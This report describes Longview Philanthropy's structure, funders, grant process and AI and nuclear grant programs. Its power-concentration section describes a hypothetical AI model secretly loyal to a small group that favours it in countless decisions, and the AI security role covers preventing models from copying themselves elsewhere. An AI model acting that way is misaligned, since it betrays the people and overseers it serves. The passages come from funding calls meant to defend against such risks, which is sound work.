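# Longview Philanthropy: advising major donors on AI and existential risk

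## How Longview works, who pays for it and how much money it moves

Longview Philanthropy is a nonprofit that helps wealthy people decide where to give their money and makes grants from its own funds. It works mainly on global catastrophic risks, which could cause harm worldwide, especially those from advanced AI and nuclear weapons. Some of these risks are existential, meaning they could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. Natalie Cargill, a barrister, founded Longview in London in 2018. Donors pay nothing for its advice. In a spring 2026 job advertisement, *Business Operations Analyst/Associate*, Longview said it was on track to be that year's second-largest grantmaker in AI safety and that year's largest in nuclear weapons policy.

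### Origins, structure and staff

Longview spent its early years inside a larger charity. *Longview Philanthropy*, an outdated listing from the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, places it within the Effective Ventures Foundation, which housed several projects of the effective altruism movement (people who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and time). Longview later left and set up its own legal entities.

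According to Longview Philanthropy's *Organizational Structure*, the name covers both Longview Inc. Ltd, a not-for-profit company in England and Wales, and Longview Philanthropy USA Inc., an American charity. The charity has been tax-exempt since February 2024, according to *Longview Philanthropy USA Inc*, a summary of US tax agency data. Longview Philanthropy used to describe the British company as a subsidiary of the American charity, but now calls them separate and independent organizations that collaborate, each with its own board.

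Longview Philanthropy's home page, *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*, lists offices in London, Washington and San Francisco, with some staff in New York. Longview's June 2026 job advertisement, *US AI Policy Grantmaker*, lists New York as a fourth office.

Simran Dhaliwal runs the organization as CEO. At the end of November 2026, the team page, Longview Philanthropy's *About*, listed Katie Hearsum as President and Cargill only as founder. Older pages, including Longview Philanthropy's *Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, still list Cargill as President. Hearsum joined in 2021 as an operations analyst and became chief operating officer in 2024. In late summer 2026, Longview advertised for a chief operating officer or director of operations on the effective altruism movement's *Opportunities Board*.

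Longview had 24 staff in December 2025 and planned to pass 35 by the end of 2026. In April it still had 23 full-time staff, according to Longview Philanthropy's *People Operations Associate* (2026). The November team page lists 35 people besides Cargill. Ten work on AI grants, four on nuclear grants, nine on advising donors and ten on operations. The other two are Dhaliwal and a chief of staff. At the start of 2025 Longview had four grantmakers.

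### What a donor gets

Longview's core business is advising donors on where to give. The full service is for people who give more than $1 million a year. Some of them know little about AI or nuclear policy, so it often starts with teaching, through briefings and introductions to experts and other philanthropists. The teaching also includes residential summits, according to the profile *Longview Philanthropy* on a forum for effective altruists. Longview then recommends grants, making a written case for each project, which the donor may accept or decline. If the donor accepts, Longview checks the recipient, helps with the paperwork and later reports back on the grant's results.

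Donors who don't want to choose individual projects can pay into a discretionary fund, which Longview's staff allocate without consulting them on each grant. Longview's job advertisement *Head of Development Operations*, from the winter of 2025–26, listed four such funds: the Frontier AI Fund, the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, the Digital Sentience Fund and the Emerging Challenges Fund. Longview closed the Emerging Challenges Fund, which anyone could give to, in 2026. Some of the others are private, and Longview sends their grant reports to the large donors who paid in but does not publish them.

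In 2025 Longview Philanthropy lowered its minimum giving level for some donors. People looking to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety could have an introductory call, see the AI team's top recommendations and join the Frontier AI Fund. They had to understand the case for AI risk philanthropy already, because this service does not teach it.

Longview argued that new donors could fill gaps left by the one or two very large funders that dominate AI safety. Some projects fall outside what those funders will pay for in full, some can only take money from a particular kind of donor, such as one in the right country, and others would be healthier with more than one backer. Longview claimed that a new donor who fills such a gap does "several times" as much good per dollar as an existing funder adding to its own portfolio, but the announcement includes no calculation to support this. The logic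 is sound for any single gap, but it is harder to know how many gaps there are and how quickly they close as more donors arrive.

### How a grant investigation runs

The description of Longview's method below comes from its own *Grantmaking*. Outsiders have little to check it against because Longview's reports go mostly to donors.

Staff begin by surveying whole fields. They look for problems that other funders neglect, where quick progress is possible and a solution would matter enormously. They then look for the sub-fields where more money would achieve the most. Longview gives the example of vaccine production. Before COVID-19, it was already looking for projects on faster production methods because they seemed an unusually practical way to stop a pandemic.

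Longview then draws up a longlist of projects from in-house research and a network of experts. For the most promising ones, staff write down what they would have to learn before recommending a grant. They ask what the grant's biggest effects would be, which premises the case for it depends on, how competent the key people are, how cost-effective it looks, what track record this kind of work has, why it might fail and whether it could do harm. They also ask what would happen if Longview did not recommend the grant. The answer can rule out an otherwise excellent project, because if another funder would have paid anyway, the grant mainly frees up that funder's money for its next choice.

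In the second stage, staff resolve any questions left from the first, agree on a final budget with the recipient, and make concrete predictions about what the grant will achieve. Longview recommends the grant if at least two team members then consider the opportunity exceptional.

The written report opens with a summary of the theory of change, the steps by which a project is supposed to produce its effect. It then lays out the premises and the evidence. It must also present the best case against the grant, explain why Longview still recommends it, and give a probability for each prediction. Once a donor approves, staff check the recipient's governance and legal registration and arrange the transfer. At regular check-ins afterward, they ask how the grant has done relative to expectations and whether they would make it again. Staff conduct a new investigation for each renewal.

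Much of this is good practice. Longview's business is persuading people to give, so writing the opposing case into the same document is a useful check on its advice. Numerical predictions also make mistakes hard to explain away, and they would be the best test of Longview's method if it published them with the results.

The two-person rule has become weaker as the AI grantmaking team has grown. In early 2025 the team had two people, so if both votes had to come from that team, the rule required unanimity. With ten people on the team, two enthusiasts could get a grant approved that the other eight find merely decent. That may well be deliberate. Longview describes itself as risk-neutral, which means it judges a grant by its average expected result and will take a small chance of a huge success over a safe modest one. It also practices "hits-based giving", an approach borrowed from venture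 capital, where a few big successes make up for many failures. A committee that needs broad agreement tends to reject the unusual projects this strategy depends on.

The depth of an investigation also varies. When Longview Philanthropy advertised for US policy grantmakers in June 2026, it said the work could include "very brief and rapid investigations and writeups where warranted". Longview has several times as much money to place as before and many new people on its team, so some grants probably get less than the full two-stage process. Besides assessing existing projects, the advertised role includes active grantmaking, which means creating new projects to fund, through open calls or by recruiting founders.

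### Who pays for free advice

Longview doesn't charge the donors it advises, so other funders pay its staff. The largest on public record is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It mainly spends the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures, and is by far the largest funder of AI safety work.

Open Philanthropy's first grants to Longview were small and funded events, research and the launch of a nuclear program. Most of the money came later, in two rounds for operating costs. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy* covers the first round, four grants dated from December 2023 and totaling about $4.0 million. In October 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended another $15.2 million. Its later grants list and Good Ventures' *Longview Philanthropy* both put that grant at about $16.0 million, so it evidently grew after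 the recommendation. Together the two rounds come to $20.0 million, about 90% of the $22.3 million in grants to Longview that Open Philanthropy lists.

The forum profile also lists Martin Crowley, Tom Crowley, Likith Govindaiah, Justin Rockefeller, Rafael Albert, and unnamed philanthropists and foundations as supporters, but gives no amounts. Rockefeller also sits on the board of the American charity. EA Forum's *Longview Philanthropy* records that the FTX Future Fund gave Longview $15 million in 2022. Coefficient's share of the budget is certainly large, but outsiders can't calculate it without knowing how much the individuals gave.

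Coefficient helps pay the salaries of Longview's staff, which may matter because part of Longview's appeal to donors is as a second opinion. Someone with $5 million for AI safety could copy Coefficient's portfolio or join one of its funds. The reason to go to Longview instead is that its staff might see something Coefficient missed, or disagree with it.

Nothing in these records suggests that Coefficient dictates Longview's recommendations, and its money is for general operations rather than particular grants. A more likely problem is that Longview has little reason to argue that Coefficient's overall portfolio is wrong, because its stated niche is to complement Coefficient by finding projects that the largest donors will not fully fund. This is fine, perhaps ideal, for a donor who trusts Coefficient's broad judgment, but it makes Longview a poor check for a donor who suspects that the whole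 field shares a blind spot.

Coefficient Giving, Longview's biggest known backer, is also building a rival service for the same clients. In a 2026 job advertisement, it set out plans for a tailored advisory practice for major philanthropists, with AI safety and biosecurity as a key part of the work. It already directed more than $250 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025 and wants eventually to pass $1 billion a year. This competition gives Longview a reason to show that its judgment differs from Coefficient Giving's. It also means the grants for Longview's running costs might one day stop.

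Longview Philanthropy added a short statement about its independence to its team page between 9 November 2026, when the page had no such text, and the end of that month. In it, Longview says it accepts no donations from companies or industry bodies with a direct commercial interest in its areas of work, including frontier AI companies. It also refuses money from those companies' founders and board members, and from foundations they control. Longview adds that donors "cannot direct or approve our grant evaluations or choice of focus areas."

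The first half is a substantial commitment, because those founders hold so much of the new wealth in AI. As worded, though, it still allows gifts from outside investors and employees of AI companies. It is also unclear whether the ban covers only money paid to Longview or also gifts that a founder might make directly to a project on Longview's advice. The second half bears on Coefficient. It rules out a backer directing Longview's advice, but it can do little about the influence that comes from Longview knowing what its main backer thinks.

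### How much money

Longview measures its scale by the money it directs. According to its 2025 job advertisement *AI Grantmaker (Generalist or US AI Policy)*, this consists of gifts that donors make on its recommendations and grants from the funds it holds.

Longview Philanthropy's figure for the money it moved in 2025 has risen with each report. Late in the year it put the figure at over $50 million, across more than 50 projects. By December the figure was over $60 million, more than twice the 2024 total, and by spring 2026 it was over $70 million, compared with roughly $100 million for the whole of 2018 to 2024. Gifts made or recorded around the turn of the year would explain the increases. The seven-year total Longview reported in April, more than $166 million, is close to the sum of those last two figures.

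Over the winter, Longview expected to move more than $100 million in 2026. A few months later, it was aiming for about $200 million.

Longview's website also gives a running total for AI alone, which rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June 2026. The increase of $177 million in about half a year is about twice what Longview had directed to AI in all the years before. An outside estimate from summer 2026 doubles that increase to cover twelve months, which gives about $350 million for the year.

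Doubling the half-year total is unreliable because it assumes that the second half of the year will match the first, and large gifts rarely arrive so evenly. Longview's clients make gifts of seven, eight and nine figures, and a single gift of $100 million would account for more than half of the rise. Such a donor may not give again for years. The total may also include older gifts recorded late, or pledges to be paid over several years. The doubled figure could also be too low if December brings its usual rush of giving. The safer reading is that by June Longview had come close to its $200 million aim for the year on AI alone, if the total counts only new money.

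The same outside estimate puts Longview's AI giving in 2025 at $60 million. That number comes from the December figure, which covered every cause, including nuclear weapons. The mistake may not matter much, because Longview said in April that more than $60 million had gone to AI safety alone in 2025. That is plausible if the total for all causes was above $70 million. It is also consistent with the $89 million, which would leave somewhat under $30 million for AI in all earlier years.

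The claim to second place is uncertain. The same estimate puts Coefficient's AI safety funding in 2026 at around $1 billion and that of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, at about $250 million. On those numbers, Longview would be third if it hit its $200 million target, and second only if the $350 million extrapolation were roughly right.

### Directed, granted and counterfactual

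Longview's figure for the money it directed in 2024 was around $30 million, but tax records for its American charity show far less in grants. Impala's *LONGVIEW PHILANTHROPY USA INC*, a profile of the charity, lists five grants that year worth $455,100 in total, almost half of it to the research group Rethink Priorities. The tax agency summary puts the charity's revenue at $10.0 million and its assets at $6.8 million but doesn't give a year.

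Longview's filed accounts are consistent with its headline totals, because the totals include money that never passes through Longview. When a donor reads a recommendation and wires $3 million straight to a think tank, Longview counts $3 million as directed, but its own accounts show nothing. The 2024 filing also covers only one of Longview's two legal entities, in the year that entity gained tax exemption. The filed accounts therefore cannot confirm the headline totals, which rest on Longview's own statements and donors' private records.

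Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* reports that the fund had raised $20 million and paid out $11.1 million by September 2025. A total for Longview's AI funding could include either figure, depending on whether it counts money raised or money paid out.

Donors and critics want to know how much good work got money that it would not otherwise have got, but no accounts record this counterfactual amount. Suppose a donor gives $5 million to a policy group on Longview's advice. If she had never heard of AI risk before Longview's briefings and would have given the money to an opera house, nearly all of it counts. If she had already set the money aside for AI safety and Longview changed only the recipient, only the difference in quality between the two recipients counts, and that may be large or close to nothing. If Coefficient would have funded the policy group anyway, her gift in effect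 pays for whatever Coefficient funds next. The headline figure can also be too low, because a donor who learns from Longview and then gives on her own for twenty years may never show up in it after the first gift.

According to its profile, Longview's American charity aims to "move as much impact-adjusted money as possible", meaning dollars weighted by how much good they do. The public totals are in unweighted dollars. This difference matters more as Longview's mix of clients shifts. During 2025 it worked extensively with people who already accepted the case for reducing these risks, aiming to help them give better, faster or more. Those clients make the total grow quickly, but they are also the most likely to have given to the field without Longview's help.

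Coefficient's two rounds of operating support come to about $20 million, and Longview directed very roughly $100 million across 2024 and 2025. If Longview had spent the whole subsidy in those two years (it probably lasts longer), about one directed dollar in five would have needed to be additional for the subsidy to pay for itself. That share would be easy to reach if most clients were newcomers, but much less obviously so if most had already decided to give to AI safety.

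## AI grantmaking: private funds and open calls for proposals

A donor who gives to AI safety through Longview is betting that there are good projects Coefficient Giving won't or can't pay for.

### Gaps left by the largest funder

Longview Philanthropy claims that such a gift does several times as much good as one from an existing funder. A simple model gives an idea of what would have to be true for this claim to hold.

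If the largest funder's last dollar is worth 1, a new donor's dollar that only frees up the funder's own money is also worth about 1. If nobody else would have paid for the project, the new dollar is worth *v*, the value of a dollar spent on that project. With a probability *p* that the project would otherwise go unfunded, the new dollar's expected value is *pv* + (1 − *p*). For that to reach 3, *v* has to be 5 when *p* is 50%, and about 3.2 even when *p* is 90%.

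So Longview needs projects that are several times better than what Coefficient funds at the margin, but that Coefficient doesn't fund. If Coefficient rejected a project as weak, the donor has to believe that Longview is the better judge. A high *v* is much easier to believe when the obstacle has nothing to do with merit. For example, a policy group might need a donor in its own country, or might lose credibility if a single billionaire funded it entirely. Such cases probably exist, but each needs only a limited amount of money, and the multiplier falls as that need is met.

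Longview may well have numbers that would settle this. Aidan O'Gara, a program officer there at the time, wrote on a forum under the username aog that staff use cost-effectiveness estimates and look for the best opportunities "for the marginal donor". Publishing a few of those estimates, even without the projects' names, would help a lot.

Events in 2026 have strengthened Longview's argument for a wider range of donors. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the fortunes of major funders such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz depend heavily on AI, as does the money of AI company employees and the OpenAI Foundation. If so, a crash in AI valuations could hit most of the field's funders at once. Donors whose wealth comes from elsewhere provide some insurance, although one person Chen consulted replied that safety funding might be worth much less if AI had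 stalled. How much insurance Longview's clients provide depends on where their wealth comes from. One of its early group events was for finance professionals, and another was for employees of a tech company.

Money may become less scarce. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (September 2026) put the next wave of funding at $40 billion a year and tied it to two stock market listings. Anthropic has since gone public. According to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the company has pledged 5% of its shares and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Much of this may go to other causes, but a small part would close many of the gaps that exist only because funders ran out of money. Other gaps could widen, because groups that test Anthropic's models or lobby for laws to restrain the company have good reason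 to want money from someone else. Longview is well suited to fund these groups because it refuses money from AI company founders.

### The Frontier AI Fund

Longview opened the private Frontier AI Fund in late 2024 to meet urgent needs, start new organizations and expand the best existing ones. From December 2024 to September 2025, the fund disbursed $11.1 million to 18 organizations, an average of about $617,000 each. Longview does not name the recipients but says they work on research, engineering, field-building, communications and advocacy meant to influence how frontier AI is built and regulated.

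The amount the fund has raised is less clear. Longview reported $8.6 million in early 2025 and about $9 million in a job advertisement that closed that June. A machine-written wiki entry, *Longview Philanthropy*, listed $13 million in January 2026. By June 2026 Longview was reporting $20 million, all of it supposedly from the fund's first nine months. That would mean the fund took in about $11 million in the summer of 2025, more than in the whole period before. One large gift could explain this. Longview may also have updated the total and forgotten to change the dates, which would fit the wiki's lower figure. By August Longview had removed both the amount raised and the amount disbursed from the fund's page.

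The fund is a fairly small part of Longview's AI work. Even if all $11.1 million counted toward 2025, it would be less than a fifth of what Longview says it moved to AI safety that year. Most of the rest presumably went straight from donors to projects. Staff decide whether to pay for a project from a fund or recommend it to an individual donor, so people who give to the fund rely on staff to divide the best projects fairly between the fund and individual donors.

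### Hardware that can verify how AI chips are used

Longview also uses open calls to attract proposals on problems it has chosen. In 2025 it offered $2 million to $10 million for technical work on hardware-enabled mechanisms. These are changes to AI chips, or to the software that runs on them, that make it easier to verify how someone is using the chips. Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* gives three uses: enforcing export controls, protecting model weights from theft, and checking compliance with international agreements on AI. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.)

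Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* develops location verification further than its other ideas. It favors a method in which servers at known locations send a signal to a chip and time its reply. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 5 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 500 kilometers away. Longview wanted accuracy of roughly 100 to 500 kilometers, which is enough to tell many countries apart without revealing the exact building. A smuggler who delays the reply only makes the chip look farther away, but could cheat more effectively by extracting the chip's secret key and putting it in another machine near the server. Longview wanted researchers to test for that attack too.

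Another proposal was offline licensing, in which a chip slows down unless it holds a valid, cryptographically signed license. Together with location checks, this would let a regulator cut off smuggled chips automatically. Longview also wanted secure limits on how fast data can leave the machines that store a model. At one megabyte per second, for instance, a thief would need almost six days to copy 500 gigabytes of weights. Other projects could use sensors to infer from a chip's power use, heat or electromagnetic emissions whether it is training a model or running one.

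All of this hardware would sit in buildings owned by the people it is meant to constrain, so Longview also invited work on tamper-resistant enclosures and paid attempts to break existing designs. It acknowledged that ordinary companies mostly don't try to cheat and don't need such measures, while a hostile state that doesn't mind being caught could probably defeat them. Longview was aiming at cheats who fear detection, which makes the hardware more useful for catching secret violations of a treaty than for stopping a country that has decided to abandon one.

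Longview preferred designs that could work within one to five years on existing Nvidia chips. It also considered starting an organization to build "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", secure processors that could enforce many rules on a chip. That organization's first grant might have been $2 million to $10 million, the same range as the budget for the whole call, so a serious attempt would have left little money for other projects.

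Before Longview's call, Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson backed a 2024 funding round on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024). Longview's call added a wider range of simpler mechanisms, some of which chip owners could install much sooner.

### From digital sentience to digital minds

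In May 2025, Longview launched the Digital Sentience Consortium with Macroscopic Ventures and The Navigation Fund. It supported work on whether AI systems could be conscious or have experiences that matter morally, and on how society should respond. *Digital minds in 2025*, a review of the field, describes this as the first large-scale funding call on the subject. The Navigation Fund later handed its part to the Astera Institute.

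The program's manager, economist Zach Freitas-Groff, explained his reasons in *Digital sentience funding opportunities* (posted as zdgroff, 2025). He wrote that only a few dozen people worked on these questions full-time, while society might be about to create huge numbers of systems whose nature it doesn't understand. Early choices could be hard to undo, because later AI systems may descend from today's models and laws and institutions last a long time. He planned to try many approaches and see which worked.

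The consortium had three programs. Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience* offered one or two years of pay, at $55,000 to $100,000 a year through a university or $80,000 to $125,000 directly. Researchers could, for example, look for computational signs of consciousness or test whether a model can report accurately on its own internal states. Its *Career Transition Fellowships on Digital Sentience* paid living stipends to students, AI researchers, civil servants and others who wanted to move into the field. The third program, for applied work, covered new organizations, conferences, policy research and public communication. In its 2025 *Request for Proposals*, Longview called the small number of people in the field the main bottleneck.

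After the call closed, Longview opened the private Digital Sentience Fund. According to Granted AI's *Digital Sentience Fund*, a listing site's copy of Longview's text, about $2.5 million in vetted projects were still waiting for money. If so, there was a small funding gap of the kind Longview describes, but this doesn't show that the projects were several times better than what existing funders were paying for.

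In late 2025, a commenter on a Longview Philanthropy forum post endorsed the Frontier AI Fund but not the Digital Sentience Fund, though they held the second view weakly. They expected the Digital Sentience Fund to pay for a mix of consciousness research and unfocused field-building, and thought it should instead start from what would make the long-term future go well and work backward. Freitas-Groff replied that this was his goal too, provided AI doesn't take over first, and that he thought broad research and field-building were among the best ways to achieve it.

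The commenter wasn't convinced. They expected new recruits to mostly study whether current AIs are conscious and how to treat them better in the short term, and thought Longview probably couldn't redirect them later to bigger questions, such as what kinds of minds will eventually fill the universe. They therefore considered the field-building worth roughly nothing. Another reply argued that the long-term outcome will depend largely on a political decision about AI systems, and that the best preparation is a community with a reputation for good research, a better idea of what to aim for, and the trust of the people who will make that decision. Such a community, it argued, would have to study present-day AI.

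The reply about politics seems more persuasive, since people with no expertise on today's systems are unlikely to have much influence when the decision comes. But the commenter's worry about recruits is empirical, and nobody in the exchange had evidence on it. Longview had at least tried to select for the right interests by looking, already in 2025, for applicants who understood how digital sentience bears on existential risk from AI. The first fellows' work in a few years will be better evidence.

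Longview ran a broader version of the call, named "digital minds", in 2026, with a deadline of July 24. The *Request for Proposals* offered typical project grants of $50,000 to $2 million, research fellowships of up to $150,000 a year and shorter career fellowships. It covered the legal position of AI systems as well as their possible sentience. In *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview*, Freitas-Groff wrote that he now wanted more work on what it would mean for an AI to experience something as good or bad, on whether models' reports about themselves are accurate, and on trade between AI agents. He had also become relatively more interested in how society should respond to AI that has moral status or merely seems to.

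Longview recognized that people might err by ignoring real suffering, or by sympathizing with AI models so much that they block measures needed to control them. It asked applicants what they would do without the money, and for the career fellowships it gave priority to those who could not easily do the work otherwise. The answers give Longview some evidence about whether its grants support work that would not have happened without them.

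### Extreme power concentration

A Longview program officer announced another call for proposals in 2026, in *New RFP on extreme power concentration*. It concerned the possibility that AI will let a small group gain lasting control over everyone else's lives. Longview's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed on July 2, describes three ways this might happen.

- AI could replace the people whose cooperation rulers need. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers, judges and officials, any of whom might refuse an order. If machines do their jobs, that check largely disappears.
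- The people who control the most advanced AI could keep it for themselves. They might then outmatch everyone else in weapons research, hacking, persuasion, legal strategy and the development of still better AI.
- A model could be loyal to one person or a small group above any law or moral limit. If the loyalty were secret and the model were in wide use across governments and markets, it could favor its master in millions of small decisions.

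Longview thinks steps that are hard to reverse could come within five years, but says it has no detailed forecast of how. It expected typical grants to provide $100,000 to $2 million a year for 6 to 18 months, and successful projects could receive larger renewals. It offered separate career funding, usually for about three months, to people who wanted to move into the area. Longview excluded partisan projects and any that aimed to influence elections.

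The twelve priority areas range from basic research to building more computing capacity in democracies. For secret loyalties, Longview suggested keeping an independent register of digital fingerprints of model weights, so that inspectors can tell whether someone has swapped or altered a model. Another area is AI that follows the law, where the hard part is deciding what a model should do when an order looks valid but the model predicts a court would strike it down. Longview also wanted ways for legislators and courts to inspect the records of AI agents in government, and chains of command for autonomous weapons that don't concentrate too much control.

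Longview judged proposals on five criteria:

- a plausible theory of change
- the applicant's track record
- strategic judgment
- awareness of how the project could backfire
- cost-effectiveness

The fourth is especially important here because defenses against one kind of control can create another. Longview warned that tools for detecting secret loyalties could help a state control how companies train models. Its hardware call has the same problem. Whoever holds the signing keys for a chip licensing system can slow down other people's chips, and a government might use that power to cripple its rivals. Longview's preference for local, decentralized enforcement reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to issue the licenses.

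### Who decides

Michael Aird leads the AI team. In November 2026, Longview's team page listed three program officers with their own specialties. Freitas-Groff covers digital minds, AI governance in middle powers, and how to make the future better once transformative AI exists. Ajay Karpur leads on AI security, which means preventing people from stealing or sabotaging advanced systems and preventing the systems from copying themselves elsewhere. Will Hodgkins leads on technical AI governance, including verifying how people use computing power. Luke Marks also works on compute verification, and Austin Smith also works on digital minds. Ben Stewart and Harrison Gietz investigate AI grants without a listed specialty, and Suryansh Mehta is the program's chief of staff.

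US policy looks thinly staffed for an area Longview calls a main priority. In June Longview named O'Gara, Kendrea Beers and Aird as the people working on it and advertised for one to three more, hoping to make offers in July. By November O'Gara was no longer on the team page, and Beers was the only person listed with a focus on US policy. Aird and the generalists may be doing part of the work, and new hires may not have started yet. But requests on US policy can be urgent and political mistakes can do damage, which makes a shortage of specialists awkward.

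### The case for private reports

Longview has not listed awards on the pages for any of its four calls. The two from 2025 closed more than a year ago. For the two from 2026, staff may still be deciding or finishing the paperwork.

Longview sends reports on its private funds only to donors, which it says lets it support confidential, ambitious or higher-variance projects. Confidentiality is a good reason in some cases. For example, a group that monitors secret deals between governments and AI companies may not want to reveal who funds it. The argument about variance is weaker, because a funder that expects many failures can say so in advance, and publishing the failures would show whether the successes make up for them.

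The drawback is that outsiders can't check Longview's work. They can't see whether the Frontier AI Fund's 18 recipients had other funders waiting, or what the recipients achieved. The forum commenter's endorsement doesn't answer these questions, because the commenter was predicting that the fund would choose good charities, not reviewing its grants. People considering a gift of more than $100,000 can learn more from the fund's first report, but that report comes from the organization asking for their money.

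Longview could publish much more without exposing anyone. It could give totals by area and name recipients after a delay unless they object. It already requires companies funded through the power concentration call to publish what they produce with the money, unless there are security reasons not to.

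## The Emerging Challenges Fund: a public fund opened in 2022 and closed in 2026

For four years, donors with less than $100,000 to give could also have Longview choose grants for them by giving to the Emerging Challenges Fund. The fund accepted donations of any size and published its grants and their amounts, so outsiders can judge it better than they can judge the private funds.

### Launch

The fund opened in August 2022 as the Longtermism Fund. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future, when vastly more people may live than today, is a key moral priority. The philosopher William MacAskill was about to publish a popular book on the idea, and Townsend, Sim and Kit wrote in *Announcing the Longtermism Fund* (2022) that they wanted to give its readers something to do. They thought the fund could at best grow like the charity evaluator GiveWell, which was directing hundreds of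 millions of dollars in donations a year.

Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities, proposed the fund. It handled donations and wrote the fund's public reports, while Longview chose the grants. Small donors could already give to the Long-Term Future Fund, run by EA Funds, but that fund mostly backed individuals and young projects that newcomers might find hard to judge. The new fund would support larger organizations whose work needed less explaining.

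The launch post acknowledged that big funders would often respond to the fund's grants by giving less to the same organizations. It didn't treat this as a problem, because those funders could then spend the money on other good projects, but it warned that donors with different priorities from Open Philanthropy's or Longview's might not want to give. It suggested that big funders might cut back less once the fund was large enough to look for its own projects.

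### Two extra tests

Longview applied two tests to projects that met its usual criteria. The first was whether the project had a theory of change that Longview could make public and that would appeal to many kinds of donor. The second was whether the project would benefit from diverse funders, for example because it needed to show that it was independent of the AI industry or of a single rich backer. At the launch, passing either test could be enough. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (2025) shows that by November 2025 the first test was a requirement and grantees "often, though not always" passed the second.

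The first test rules out some grants that a private fund could make, such as paying for discreet talks with officials who would walk away if anyone publicized them, or backing an unknown researcher whose strange idea takes an hour to explain. Some grants are harder to classify. In 2024 the Emerging Challenges Fund supported unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts. The participants may well want privacy, but it is easy to see why talking might help.

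Nuño Sempere, commenting on the launch post, suspected that the best opportunities might be too hard to explain for this fund. Another commenter replied that this would matter less than it seemed, since a skilled grantmaker who found a great but obscure project could pass it to another funder. This is a good answer in Longview's case, because it could recommend the project to one of its wealthy clients. But it also suggests that the tests mostly determined which source of money was used for a project, and much less often whether Longview supported it at all.

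Someone from EA Funds added that obscure projects already had good funding options in the Long-Term Future Fund and a grant program at the FTX Future Fund. The FTX program ended within months, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed. EA Funds closed the Long-Term Future Fund in 2026.

### The first grants

By December 2022 the fund had raised just over $175,000 from 295 donors, according to Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2022), and it gave away nearly all of it in four grants. The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, got $70,000 for graduate students, other researchers and infrastructure. SecureBio got $60,000 for work on extreme biological risks, including an air sanitation trial. Rethink Priorities got $30,000 for research on existential risks. The Council on Strategic Risks got $15,000 for nuclear policy, much less than Longview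 later gave it.

The organizers spread the money across causes because even expert grantmakers disagreed about which risk the next dollar would be best spent on. They planned to drop this policy if one cause proved persistently better than the others.

The launch post had promised grants about once a quarter, but the next round, five grants worth $562,000, came in August 2023. The table compares the plans in Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2023) with the one-line results Longview Philanthropy gave when it released its 2024 report on the fund.

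| Recipient | Amount | Planned use | Result, in Longview's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR (then called ARC Evals) | $220,000 | Staff, and possibly computing, to test AI models for dangerous capabilities | Automated AI evaluations |
| Harvard University | $110,000 | A computing cluster and junior researchers to study how AI models work internally | Investigated language models' beliefs and guardrails |
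| Nuclear Threat Initiative | $100,000 | Mainly an expert workshop on discouraging states from developing biological weapons | Shaped the Biological Weapons Convention |
| Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics | $80,000 | Part of the salary of a research and administration director | Supplemented research funding on catastrophic biological risks |
| Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | $52,000 | Workshops on how a conflict could escalate to nuclear war | Revealed that escalation risks are highly uncertain |

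The fund made three more grants that year: $100,000 to FAR.AI for work on weaknesses in superhuman AI systems, $50,000 to Blueprint Biosecurity, and $20,000 to a project on bias in nuclear decisions. Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund or its partners also funded five of the eight projects from 2023.

Under the Carnegie grant, James Acton and Jamie Kwong were to bring together experts on nuclear security and risk analysis to map the ways a crisis could turn into nuclear war, estimate how likely each one was, and work out which policies would reduce the danger most. Carnegie would then publish recommendations and take them to decision-makers. Longview backed the project because it addressed the most extreme nuclear risks directly and because policymakers take the Carnegie team seriously.

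The reported finding that the risks are highly uncertain concerns the second step. It may be valuable if officials had been acting on false confidence, and $52,000 is not much to pay for it. But it falls short of a common understanding of which policies work best, and a donor can't tell from it whether any decision-maker did anything differently.

The claim about the Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, is large for a grant that mainly paid for a workshop. The treaty dates from 1972, so Longview presumably means that the project influenced recent discussions about it, but even then a donor would want to know what changed.

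### An evaluation by the fund's founder

In November 2023 Giving What We Can evaluated the fund it had started. In *Evaluation report*, Townsend (2023) looked at Longview's grantmaking as a whole, partly because he expected donations to the fund to free up Longview's other money. He read internal process documents, the questionnaires Longview sends to grantees and a list of its expert advisers. He also saw some or all of the reasoning behind six past grants or investigations, and some private material on every grant the fund had made.

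Townsend was impressed by Longview's network and by how it weighed the arguments for and against each grant. For one of the fund's grants, staff had consulted two highly qualified outside advisers and made later payments depend on the first year's performance. Townsend tried to find gaps in the reasoning and couldn't, but the subject was technical and he had to trust Longview and its advisers on most of the key premises. For an older grant made outside the fund, he checked Longview's forecasts against public information and found that the grantee had done at least as well as predicted.

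He saw indirect evidence that Longview coordinates with other funders but did not check detailed examples. He saw only one project that Longview had investigated thoroughly and then not funded, so he could say little about how it rejects grants. Key considerations were confidential even for some of this public fund's grants. His team had about ten working days per organization, including planning and internal discussion, and no deep expertise in catastrophic risks.

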